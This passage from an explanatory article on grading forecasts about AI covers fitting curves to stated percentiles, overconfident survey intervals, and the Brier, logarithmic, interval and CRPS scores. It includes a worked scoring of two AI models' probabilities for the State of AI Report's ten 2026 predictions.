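3. Divide both by 0.842, because the 80th percentile of any bell curve lies 0.842 standard deviations above its middle. This gives a standard deviation σ of 0.72 for the lower half and 1.19 for the upper half.

The chance that revenue ends below *r* billion dollars is then

P(revenue < r) = Φ( ln(r / 110) / σ )

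where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and σ is 0.72 if *r* is under 110 and 1.19 if it is over. The formula returns 20%, 50% and 80% at Cotra's three figures, as it should. It also gives a 31% chance of revenue above $200 billion and about a 4% chance that revenue falls below its December 2025 level. The 80% interval that she did not state comes out at roughly $44 billion to $507 billion.

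These extra numbers depend partly on the choice of curve. A logistic curve, which resembles the bell curve but has heavier tails, also passes through Cotra's three points if fitted in the same way, so those points give no reason to prefer either curve. The logistic curve's 90th percentile is about $540 billion, close to the $507 billion above, but its 99th percentile is about $3.1 trillion, compared with $1.8 trillion on the bell curve. A grader can interpolate between a forecaster's percentiles fairly safely, but estimates far outside them depend mostly on the grader's own assumptions.

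### Carlini's 90% intervals

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who works on AI, ran a survey that shows how badly people can misjudge their own uncertainty. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) asked readers of his website about 30 questions with answers due in 2027 and 2030. Half asked for the probability of an event, and the rest asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini also offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their forecasts.

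Carlini (2025) published the distribution of answers the following February, before he could grade any of them. One question was about what percentage of other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini noticed that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the result.

For any possible result, such as beating 80% of participants, the number of ranges that contain it is the number of people who will be right if it happens. The largest such number, across all results from 0 to 100, is the most people who can be right. In an invented example, four people say 40 to 60, four say 70 to 85 and two say 90 to 99, so at most four of the ten can be right. In Carlini's data, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no more than half of the respondents could be right, although each had claimed to be 90% sure.

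The argument doesn't depend on how good AI will become. Whatever probabilities someone assigns to the possible results, the average chance that a respondent's range is right equals the expected share of respondents who are right. This share cannot exceed one half, so on average the ranges justify at most 50% confidence. Some respondents may not have been overconfident, since someone with a narrow range may have known more than the others. But Carlini found the same overconfidence on all his questions, and anyone in doubt could have answered 0 to 100.

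Some respondents were probably already wrong when they answered, because their ranges ended below 50% and, by Carlini's estimate, OpenAI's o1 could by then have finished in the top half of some contests. A few people were 90% sure that the future value of the leading AI companies would be between $300 billion and $500 billion. Carlini preferred the answer of someone who had put $2 billion to $20 trillion. That range is very likely to be right but gives almost no information, so a good scoring method also has to penalise width.

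Many respondents put the number of famous mathematical conjectures that AI would prove by 2027 at or near zero, and Carlini thought they were probably right. One explained that language models were "by and large not great at novel reasoning". In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is in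 Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

After these proofs, a range that stopped at zero looks wrong, though a range of zero to five can still contain the final count. The Riemann hypothesis may be a borderline case, because Carlini defined an AI system as one that receives no human input. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the mathematician Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

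### When a share is mistaken for a probability

Readers can also misunderstand a number that the forecaster stated clearly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented the first results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. One question described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. The paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

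The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The answers are therefore not probabilities that the scenarios will happen, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

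Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. The expert also thinks the panel's most common answer would be "rapid" 90% of the time if progress was rapid, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. This is well above 23% because the panel's errors in the more likely case, where progress isn't rapid, add about 15 percentage points, while its errors in the less likely case remove only about 2.

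When forecasters predict what share of a panel will choose an answer, the best single forecast also depends on the scoring method. In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 49 of the panel's 57 members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. If the penalty is the square of the error, as it was for this question, the expert should give the weighted average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, which is about 21 people or 37% of the panel. (The post gives 20 people, or 35%.) If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, the expert should give the more likely number, 13 people, or 23% of the panel. It is a coincidence that this equals the 23% chance of rapid progress.

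Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others gave the share of votes they expected it to receive, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

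The institute asked in this way so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but a vote of the panel will give a definite answer. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say. He also objected that the error had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted much of this but wanted to know what the experts themselves believed. He recommended asking them directly for their own probability and adding a separate question about the panel for scoring. This seems the better design, since it adds only one question and removes the ambiguity.

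The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question the panelists were asked, but they may have thought they were answering a different one.

Karger and colleagues used a clearer version in their economic survey, asking for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. They told respondents to allow for disagreement among the experts. But in their summary, they report that the average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% probability, without mentioning the panel. By titotal's argument, the probability that a scenario happens equals the probability that the panel chooses it only if the economists expect the panel to judge correctly, or if the panel's possible errors happen to cancel out.

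Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also criticizes the institute's summaries. It objects to calling superforecasters' views on when AI would beat a forecasting benchmark "bullish", and argues that the full report is more nuanced than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter.

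### Checking answers against each other

A grader can check a forecast for contradictions before the outcome shows whether it was accurate. The simplest check is that the probabilities add up to 100% when exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. The eight figures in Manifold's YouGov market add up to 101% because of rounding. Larger gaps usually mean that someone misunderstood the question or mistyped an answer.

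Forecasts that depend on a scenario allow a stricter test. Suppose someone expects growth of 2% if AI progress is slow, 3% if it is moderate and 5% if it is rapid, but 6% overall. The overall figure must lie between the lowest and highest of the others, so at least one of the four forecasts is wrong.

Karger and colleagues ran this check and six others. They emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent and invited them to reconsider, offering $50 to those who spent substantial time on it. Respondents could keep unusual answers if they meant them. The researchers discarded only forecasts that still failed the first check. For growth in 2030, this removed the forecasts of 3 of 69 economists and 106 of 401 members of the public, whom the researchers had not asked to revise their answers. The results barely changed. The economists' median for growth in 2030 stayed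 at 2.5%, and their median under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

Comparing a forecaster's probabilities for different deadlines is another check. If an event has happened by 2027, it has also happened by 2030, so the later deadline can't have the lower probability. This rule applies only to things that can't be undone, such as AI proving a conjecture. A company's value can fall, so forecasters can consistently expect a boom and then a crash. The median answer for the value of the leading AI companies was lower for 2030 than for 2027, which puzzled Carlini but isn't a contradiction.

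Forecasts of dates often also carry a condition that readers overlook. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. *If* that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, although the heading of the institute's summary gives 2050 without the condition. (The calculation treats the median answers as if they came from one person, so it is approximate.)

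Conflicts between one person's answers to different questions are harder to prove. Carlini was surprised that many respondents expected AI companies to be worth tens of trillions of dollars but did not expect AI to start improving itself, which he thought was necessary for such valuations. Most respondents also doubted that AI would greatly help non-experts cause harm, yet most estimated the damage from AI at more than a few billion dollars. If the same people answered both questions, some must have held both majority views. But they may have been thinking of damage caused by experts or by accident.

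Cotra used her median forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index to check her forecast for FrontierMath. The median implied a score of about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, which she lowered to perhaps 80% because progress tends to slow as scores near the maximum. She seems to have missed a contradiction in her revenue forecast. She describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be about $153 billion. Graders will have to use $110 billion because she gave it as her median, even if she really had the growth rate in mind.

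## Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

A scoring rule should penalise confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, but some rules that look reasonable reward forecasters for exaggerating. The two most common rules for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, reward forecasters for stating what they believe.

### What counting hits leaves out

The simplest method is to count the forecasts that gave more than 50% to what happened. Easy questions inflate this count. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

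Counting hits also ignores confidence, since forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something other than their real belief, and strictly proper if any other forecast would lower it. Counting hits is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects the same number of hits from saying 51%, 70% or 100%, so they have no reason to choose 70%.

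A rule that penalizes forecasters by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, encourages them to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes 70% and says 70%, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Saying 100% lowers it to 0.30. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that under this rule, rounding a forecast to 0% or 100% always lowers the expected penalty unless the forecaster's belief is exactly 50%.

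### The Brier score

Squaring the distance removes the incentive to exaggerate. If a forecaster states probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n questions with outcomes x₁ to xₙ, the Brier score is

B = (1/n) × [ (p₁ − x₁)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)² ]

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and saying 50% every time always gives 0.25.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would put their effort into "playing the system" instead of studying the weather. His paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed the score to prevent this. He added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as those from the formula above.

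The proof that the score rewards honesty takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's choice of p affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 70% therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 70%, 0.25 for forecasting 90% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

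### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If p is the forecast probability of the event, the score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The minus sign makes lower scores better. A forecast of 50% always gets a score of 0.693.

With the same belief q, the expected penalty is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

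and its slope is

L′(p) = (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so only p = q minimizes the penalty.

There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery's general theorem gives a way to construct them. For a yes-or-no question, the construction uses any curve over the range from 0 to 1 that bends upward everywhere, and the tangent to that curve at the stated probability p. The forecaster's score is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't, and higher scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q therefore has an expected score equal to the tangent's height at q. The tangent lies below the curve except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster states q. The curve p² − p gives the Brier score with its sign reversed. According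 to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy had already described such rules in general terms in 1956, for questions with a finite number of possible answers.

### When a 99% forecast fails

Both rules reward honesty, but they treat confident errors very differently.

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
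| 70% | 0.490 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1.000 | Infinite |

If the predicted event does not happen, a forecast of 99% receives a Brier penalty about a fifth larger than a forecast of 90%, and a logarithmic penalty twice as large. A single failed forecast of 100% receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, which later correct forecasts cannot offset, so an organiser who uses logarithmic scoring has to decide how to handle answers of 0% and 100%.

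Confident forecasts also score better when the confidence is justified. Suppose one person always says 99% and another always says 90% on the same questions. Compared with the 90% forecaster, the 99% forecaster gains slightly each time the event happens and loses much more each time it doesn't. To draw level, the 99% forecaster needs about 17 successes per failure under the Brier score and about 24 under the logarithmic score. If the events happen 95% of the time, there are 19 successes per failure, so the 99% forecaster does better under the Brier score and the 90% forecaster does better under the logarithmic score. Neither stated the true frequency, and strict propriety only guarantees that someone who said 95% would expect to beat them both.

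The difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare events, which forecasts about AI disasters often involve. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier penalties are almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. The Brier score suits a short list of ordinary questions, because no single mistake can dominate the total. The logarithmic score is better when it matters whether a small probability was 1% or 0.01%.

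### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events called 80% likely happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

A forecaster can have one ability without the other. In an invented example, 100 questions are split into two groups of 50. In the first group 10 of the events happen, and in the second 40.

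- Ana says 20% for every question in the first group and 80% for every question in the second. She is perfectly calibrated and tells the groups apart, and her Brier score is 0.16.
- Ben says 50% for everything. He is perfectly calibrated too, since half of all the events happen, but he can't tell the groups apart. His score is 0.25.
- Chloe says 40% for the first group and 60% for the second. She separates the groups as well as Ana does but is too timid, and her score is 0.20.

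If a grader puts forecasts with the same stated probability into one group, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency, so it depends only on the questions. For Chloe, the sum is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20. Ana and Ben have no calibration error, and Ben also has no discrimination.

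Brier checked calibration on 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters gave rain a chance of at least 80%, it rained half the time, and when they gave it less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell when rain was more likely, but their high probabilities were much too high. Brier noted that some early criticism of his score came from disillusionment, because the score had shown how seldom forecasters could predict rain with confidence.

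Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Chloe could reach Ana's score by moving all her forecasts further from 50%, but Ben would have to learn something about the questions. However, a yearly list of ten predictions is usually too short to check calibration.

### Improvement over a base rate

A Brier score means little until a reader knows how hard the questions were. If events of a certain kind happen 5% of the time, someone who always says 5% will average 0.0475 without knowing anything about individual cases. Graders therefore compare a forecaster with a reference forecast, usually the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened in the past:

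skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative number means worse.

Brier illustrated the comparison with ten real forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.095 on today's scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, but nobody knew in advance that it would rain three times. Always forecasting a long-run rate of, say, 20% would have scored 0.22. Compared with that reference, the actual forecaster's skill was 57%.

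Whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend on the reference forecast used for comparison. Ideally, all forecasters who know nothing about individual cases would get the same expected score, whatever constant probability they used. Jolliffe and Stephenson call this property equitability. They prove that no proper score calculated in the usual way, by averaging over separate questions, can have it, because a score that rewards honest reporting must give some constant forecasts better expected scores than others. They suggest that a forecaster who claims skill should beat the best unskilled forecast, which is a harder test than beating whichever base rate the grader chose.

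Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same questions, because easier questions can make forecasting look better than it is. A Brier score for one yearly list therefore can't be compared directly with Metaculus's score on its own AI questions.

### Ten predictions for 2026, scored

*State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) made ten predictions on 9 October 2025 without attaching probabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who opened Manifold markets on them, published probability estimates that month from himself and two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The next edition of the report, which Air Street Capital released on 8 October 2026, graded the predictions as two hits, five partials and three misses.

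The table gives Mowshowitz's first estimates, made before he opened the markets. He gave no single figure for the prediction about "AI neutrality". The last two columns show the squared errors when partials are counted as misses.

| Prediction | GPT-5-Pro | Sonnet | Mowshowitz | Verdict | GPT-5-Pro's error | Sonnet's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and AI agent advertising reaches $5 billion | 18% | 8% | 25% | Miss | 0.0324 | 0.0064 |
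| A major lab returns to open models to win over the US administration | 22% | 25% | 15% | Hit | 0.6084 | 0.5625 |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | 36% | 15% | 35% | Partial | 0.1296 | 0.0225 |
| A deepfake or AI-driven cyberattack triggers an emergency NATO or UN debate | 25% | 12% | 12% | Partial | 0.0625 | 0.0144 |
| A game generated by AI in real time is the year's most-watched on Twitch | 14% | 3% | 5% | Miss | 0.0196 | 0.0009 |
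| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | 25% | 20% | None | Miss | 0.0625 | 0.0400 |
| A film made largely with AI wins audience praise and sparks a backlash | 68% | 55% | 80% | Partial | 0.4624 | 0.3025 |
| A Chinese lab takes the lead on a major leaderboard | 74% | 60% | 55% | Hit | 0.0676 | 0.1600 |
| Opposition to data centres sways US elections | 23% | 18% | 15% | Partial | 0.0529 | 0.0324 |
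| Trump issues an unconstitutional order to ban state AI laws | 35% | 35% | 25% | Partial | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | | **0.162** | **0.126** |

GPT-5-Pro gave the leaderboard prediction a 74% chance, and it came true, so the squared error was (1 − 0.74)² = 0.0676. Its ten squared errors add up to 1.6204, an average of 0.162. Sonnet's add up to 1.2641, an average of 0.126.

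Counting correct answers would not have shown the difference between the two models. Both gave more than 50% to the same two predictions, the film and the Chinese lab. If predictions that only partly came true count as misses, both models were on the right side of 50% on eight of the ten questions, the same score as answering "no" to all ten.

The ranking depends on how partials are scored. Graders mark a prediction as partial when it was broadly right but failed a specific condition. The report's second accuracy figure counts a partial as half a hit. If the five partials are scored as 0.5 instead of 0, GPT-5-Pro's score falls to 0.100 and Sonnet's to 0.116, which reverses their order. The next table also shows the scores when partials count as hits or are excluded.

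| Treatment of partials | GPT-5-Pro | Sonnet | 53% every time | Best constant forecast in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 0.162 | 0.126 | 0.269 | 0.160 (20%) |
| Half a hit | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.123 (45%) |
| Hit | 0.288 | 0.356 | 0.239 | 0.210 (70%) |
| Left out | 0.158 | 0.154 | 0.257 | 0.240 (40%) |

The two models score almost the same on the five predictions with a clear verdict, so nearly all the difference between them comes from the partials. Counting a partial as half a hit instead of a miss changes its penalty from p² to (p − 0.5)², a change of 0.25 − p, so a forecaster who gave it more than 25% gains. GPT-5-Pro gains more than Sonnet because its estimates for the five partials averaged 37%, against Sonnet's 27%. Sonnet leads until a partial is worth about 0.34 of a hit, and GPT-5-Pro leads above that. The order also reverses under the logarithmic score, where lower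 is better. Sonnet leads with 0.395 against 0.502 when partials count as misses, and GPT-5-Pro leads with 0.639 against 0.678 when they count as half a hit.

Half credit also changes what an honest forecaster should say. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a hit and a 30% chance of a partial should say 20% if partials count as misses, but 35% if they earn half credit. Nobody told the models which quantity to estimate. Counting partials as misses seems closer to the plain meaning of "how likely is this prediction to come true?", so 0.162 and 0.126 are probably the fairer figures, but the case isn't strong enough to name a winner.

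The column for 53% uses the State of AI Report's hit rate on its predictions from 2018 to 2024. When partly correct predictions count as misses, both models beat this constant forecast, with skill of 40% for GPT-5-Pro and 53% for Sonnet. Much of that skill came from assigning lower probabilities to a list that was harder than usual. GPT-5-Pro's probabilities add up to 3.4 expected hits and Sonnet's to 2.5, compared with 5.3 for the constant forecast and an actual total of two. GPT-5-Pro shows no skill against a constant forecast of 20%, the best one in hindsight. Sonnet still does, because its probabilities separated hits from misses better. Comparing each of the two hits with each of the eight other predictions gives 16 pairs. Sonnet gave the hit the higher probability in 14 of them, and GPT-5-Pro did so in ten.

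Mowshowitz did worse than both models on the nine questions he gave a figure for. When partial results count as misses, he scored 0.206, compared with 0.173 for GPT-5-Pro and 0.136 for Sonnet. When they get half credit, he scored 0.159, compared with 0.104 for GPT-5-Pro and 0.125 for Sonnet. Most of his penalty came from two forecasts, 80% for the film and 15% for the return to open models. He had taken the open-models question to mean that one of about five leading labs would release its best model openly, but the graders counted releases by Poolside and Nvidia, among others.

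### Two wordings of the Trump prediction

Mowshowitz and the models assessed the prediction that "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation". The State of AI Report graded a stricter version, which specified an order "that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS", the US Supreme Court. The stricter wording may be the original, since *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025), dated three days after the report, already mentions a Supreme Court ruling. The launch essay from Air Street Press (2025) shortened the prediction to "Trump bans state AI laws."

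The difference is large. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* explains that Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Manifold's *SOAI#10* used the looser wording, and traders there at one point put the chance of a "yes" at 82%. When the report graded the prediction in October 2026, it had found no matching Supreme Court decision. The models' 35% estimates were therefore for a looser question than the one the report graded.

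Dropping the prediction leaves nine questions. If partials count as misses, GPT-5-Pro then scores 0.166 and Sonnet 0.127. If partials get half credit, GPT-5-Pro scores 0.109 and Sonnet stays at 0.127, so the ranking still reverses. Dropping the prediction could not have changed this, because both models gave it 35% and it added the same penalty to each total.

### How little ten questions can prove

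The differences between the two models' penalties on each question give a rough error bar. When partials count as misses, Sonnet's penalty was lower by 0.036 on average. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.066, so the standard error is 0.066/√10, or 0.021. A 95% range for the real difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.08, which includes zero. With half credit for partials, GPT-5-Pro leads by 0.016 with a standard error of 0.018, so that lead could easily be chance too.

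Even if GPT-5-Pro's ten probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, Sonnet would get the better Brier score about 37% of the time. A single verdict can also change each model's score by more than the gap between the two scores. If the graders had called the return to open models a miss, GPT-5-Pro's score would have fallen from 0.162 to 0.106 and Sonnet's from 0.126 to 0.076.

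These results are also weak evidence about current AI forecasters, since both models date from 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several newer systems have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on that benchmark.

The error bars are probably too narrow because they treat the ten results as independent. The same team graded every prediction, so a stricter or looser reading of words such as "major" and "meaningful" could have changed several verdicts at once.

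## Scoring numerical forecasts and ranking the entrants

A forecast of a quantity is almost never exactly right, so a grader has to measure how far off it was and judge whether the forecaster's stated uncertainty was reasonable. For example, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was nearly twice that, at $30.4 billion.

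### Single numbers and percentiles

The simplest penalty is the absolute error, |x − m|, the distance between the forecast m and the outcome x. The crowd median of $16 billion was $14.4 billion too low. A forecast of $44.8 billion would have had the same absolute error, but it seems a smaller mistake because it is 47% above the outcome, while the outcome was 90% above the crowd median. The error in logarithms, |ln x − ln m|, measures the ratio between forecast and outcome instead of the distance, and is 0.64 for the crowd median and 0.39 for $44.8 billion.

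Both penalties reward forecasters for stating their true median. Raising a forecast by $1 billion adds to the error if the outcome is lower and reduces it if the outcome is higher, so the change stops helping once a lower outcome is as likely as a higher one. Taking logarithms doesn't change which outcomes lie above the forecast, so the best answer is still the median. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that squared error instead rewards forecasters for stating the mean. A small chance of enormous revenue can pull the mean far above the median, and an organiser who asks for medians but scores them by squared error then rewards forecasters for giving a different number from the one requested.

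Other percentiles need a lopsided penalty, called the quantile or pinball loss. If q is the forecast for the percentile τ (0.8 for the 80th), then

loss = τ × (x − q) if x is at or above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − x) if x is below q

Ajeya Cotra's 80th percentile for the three companies' revenue in December 2026 is $300 billion. If revenue comes to $400 billion, her loss will be 0.8 × 100, or 80. If it comes to $200 billion, her loss will be 0.2 × 100, or 20. Raising the forecast by $1 billion lowers the loss by 0.8 if revenue is above it and increases the loss by 0.2 if revenue is below it. The expected loss is therefore lowest when revenue is four times as likely to be below the forecast as above it, which is what an 80th percentile means. For a median, the loss is half the absolute error.

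### The interval score

An interval should be narrow, but it should also contain the outcome as often as the forecaster claims. The interval score combines both requirements. For an interval from l to u that the forecaster thinks has a chance of 1 − α of containing the outcome,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − x, x − u, 0)

The score is the width of the interval plus a multiple of the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the multiple is 10.

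For the 2025 revenue question, an invented forecast of $10 billion to $25 billion has a width of 15 and misses the outcome by 5.4, so it scores 15 + 10 × 5.4 = 69. A second invented forecast, $8 billion to $40 billion, contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 32. The wider interval wins, but the narrower one would have won if revenue had been between $10 billion and $26.7 billion.

The multiple of 10 keeps forecasters honest. Raising the upper end by $1 billion always costs one point, and it saves ten points if the outcome lies above the interval. It is therefore worth doing until the chance of an outcome above the interval falls to 10%. The same argument applies at the lower end, so the best interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. (The interval score is also 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends.)

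On a logarithmic scale, the width becomes ln(u/l) and the distance also becomes the logarithm of a ratio. The table adds two more invented intervals because the first two rank in the same order on both scales.

| 80% interval | Score in billions of dollars | Score in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| $10 to 25 billion | 15 + 54 = 69 | 0.92 + 1.96 = 2.87 |
| $8 to 40 billion | 32 | 1.61 |
| $20 to 60 billion | 40 | 1.10 |
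| $5 to 35 billion | 30 | 1.95 |

The last interval ranks first of the four in dollars but third in logarithms. In dollars, it is the narrowest interval that contains the outcome, but it runs from about the starting figure of $4.7 billion to seven times that amount. The interval from $20 billion to $60 billion ranks first in logarithms because its upper end is only three times its lower end.

The choice of scale matters even more for very wide ranges. In Carlini's survey, the 90% intervals for the value of the leading AI companies included $2 billion to $20 trillion, which he preferred, and $300 billion to $500 billion. The penalty for missing a 90% interval is 20 times the distance from the value to the nearest limit. If the value turned out to be $1 trillion, the narrow range would score better in billions of dollars, with 10,200 against 19,998, even though the value was twice its upper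 limit. In logarithms the wide range would score better, with 9.2 against 14.4. Logarithms seem clearly better for quantities that grow by multiples, as revenue does, and an organiser should announce the scale before anyone enters.

### Scoring a whole probability curve

A forecaster who gives a full curve has in effect answered a yes-or-no question about every possible threshold: will revenue be at most $10 billion, at most $11 billion, and so on? The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier penalty to each of these questions and adds up the results:

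CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[x ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z, and 1[x ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome x was at most z and 0 otherwise. Forecasters get their best expected score at each threshold by reporting the probability they believe, so doing this at every threshold also gives them their best expected total.

Suppose someone had spread their probability evenly between $10 billion and $50 billion. They would have given a 25% chance that revenue would be $20 billion or less. Revenue was higher, so the penalty at that threshold is 0.25², or 0.0625. Adding the penalties for all thresholds gives a CRPS of 3.3, in billions of dollars. If a grader treats a single number as a forecast made with complete certainty, its CRPS equals its absolute error, so the crowd median would score 14.4.

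For a forecast given as a curve, the logarithmic score is −ln f(x), where f(x) is the forecast's probability density at the outcome x. The even spread over $40 billion has a density of 1/40 per billion dollars, so its score is 3.69.

Two forecasts can have the same logarithmic score but very different CRPS values. Suppose Dan and Eva both spread a 10% chance evenly over revenue between $30 billion and $40 billion. Dan puts the remaining 90% between $25 billion and $30 billion, and Eva puts it between $5 billion and $10 billion. Both have a density of 0.01 at the outcome of $30.4 billion, so both get a logarithmic score of 4.61. The CRPS is 1.7 for Dan and 17.9 for Eva, because Dan's 90% was much closer to the outcome.

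*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) argues for the logarithmic score. In its example, a football team wins a match. A forecaster who gave 55% to a win, 45% to a draw and 0% to a loss gets a slightly worse Brier score than one who gave 50%, 30% and 20%, despite having given the win a higher probability. MacKay objects to scoring the probabilities of things that did not happen. But win, draw and loss are separate categories, while revenue of $29 billion is very close to revenue of $30.4 billion. Most people would say that Dan forecast better than Eva, which favours the CRPS for quantities.

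The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigned no probability to what happened. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform prevents this by adding an even layer of probability to every curve. The layer is 0.01 high on a scale where a flat forecast over the question's whole range has a height of 1. If the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus takes the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes beyond that end of the range and scores it as it would a yes-or-no forecast.

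The logarithmic score also ranks the entrants in the same order whether the forecasts are expressed in dollars or in logarithms of dollars. Changing the scale multiplies every forecaster's density at the outcome by the same number, which adds the same constant to every score. Under the interval score and the CRPS, the order can depend on the scale.

### Putting different questions on one scale

Forecasting questions use different units, such as billions of dollars or percentage points on a benchmark, so an organiser can't just add up the errors. A common solution is to compare each entrant with the others who answered the same question. Metaculus does this with its peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Higher scores are better, and the scores on each question add up to zero.

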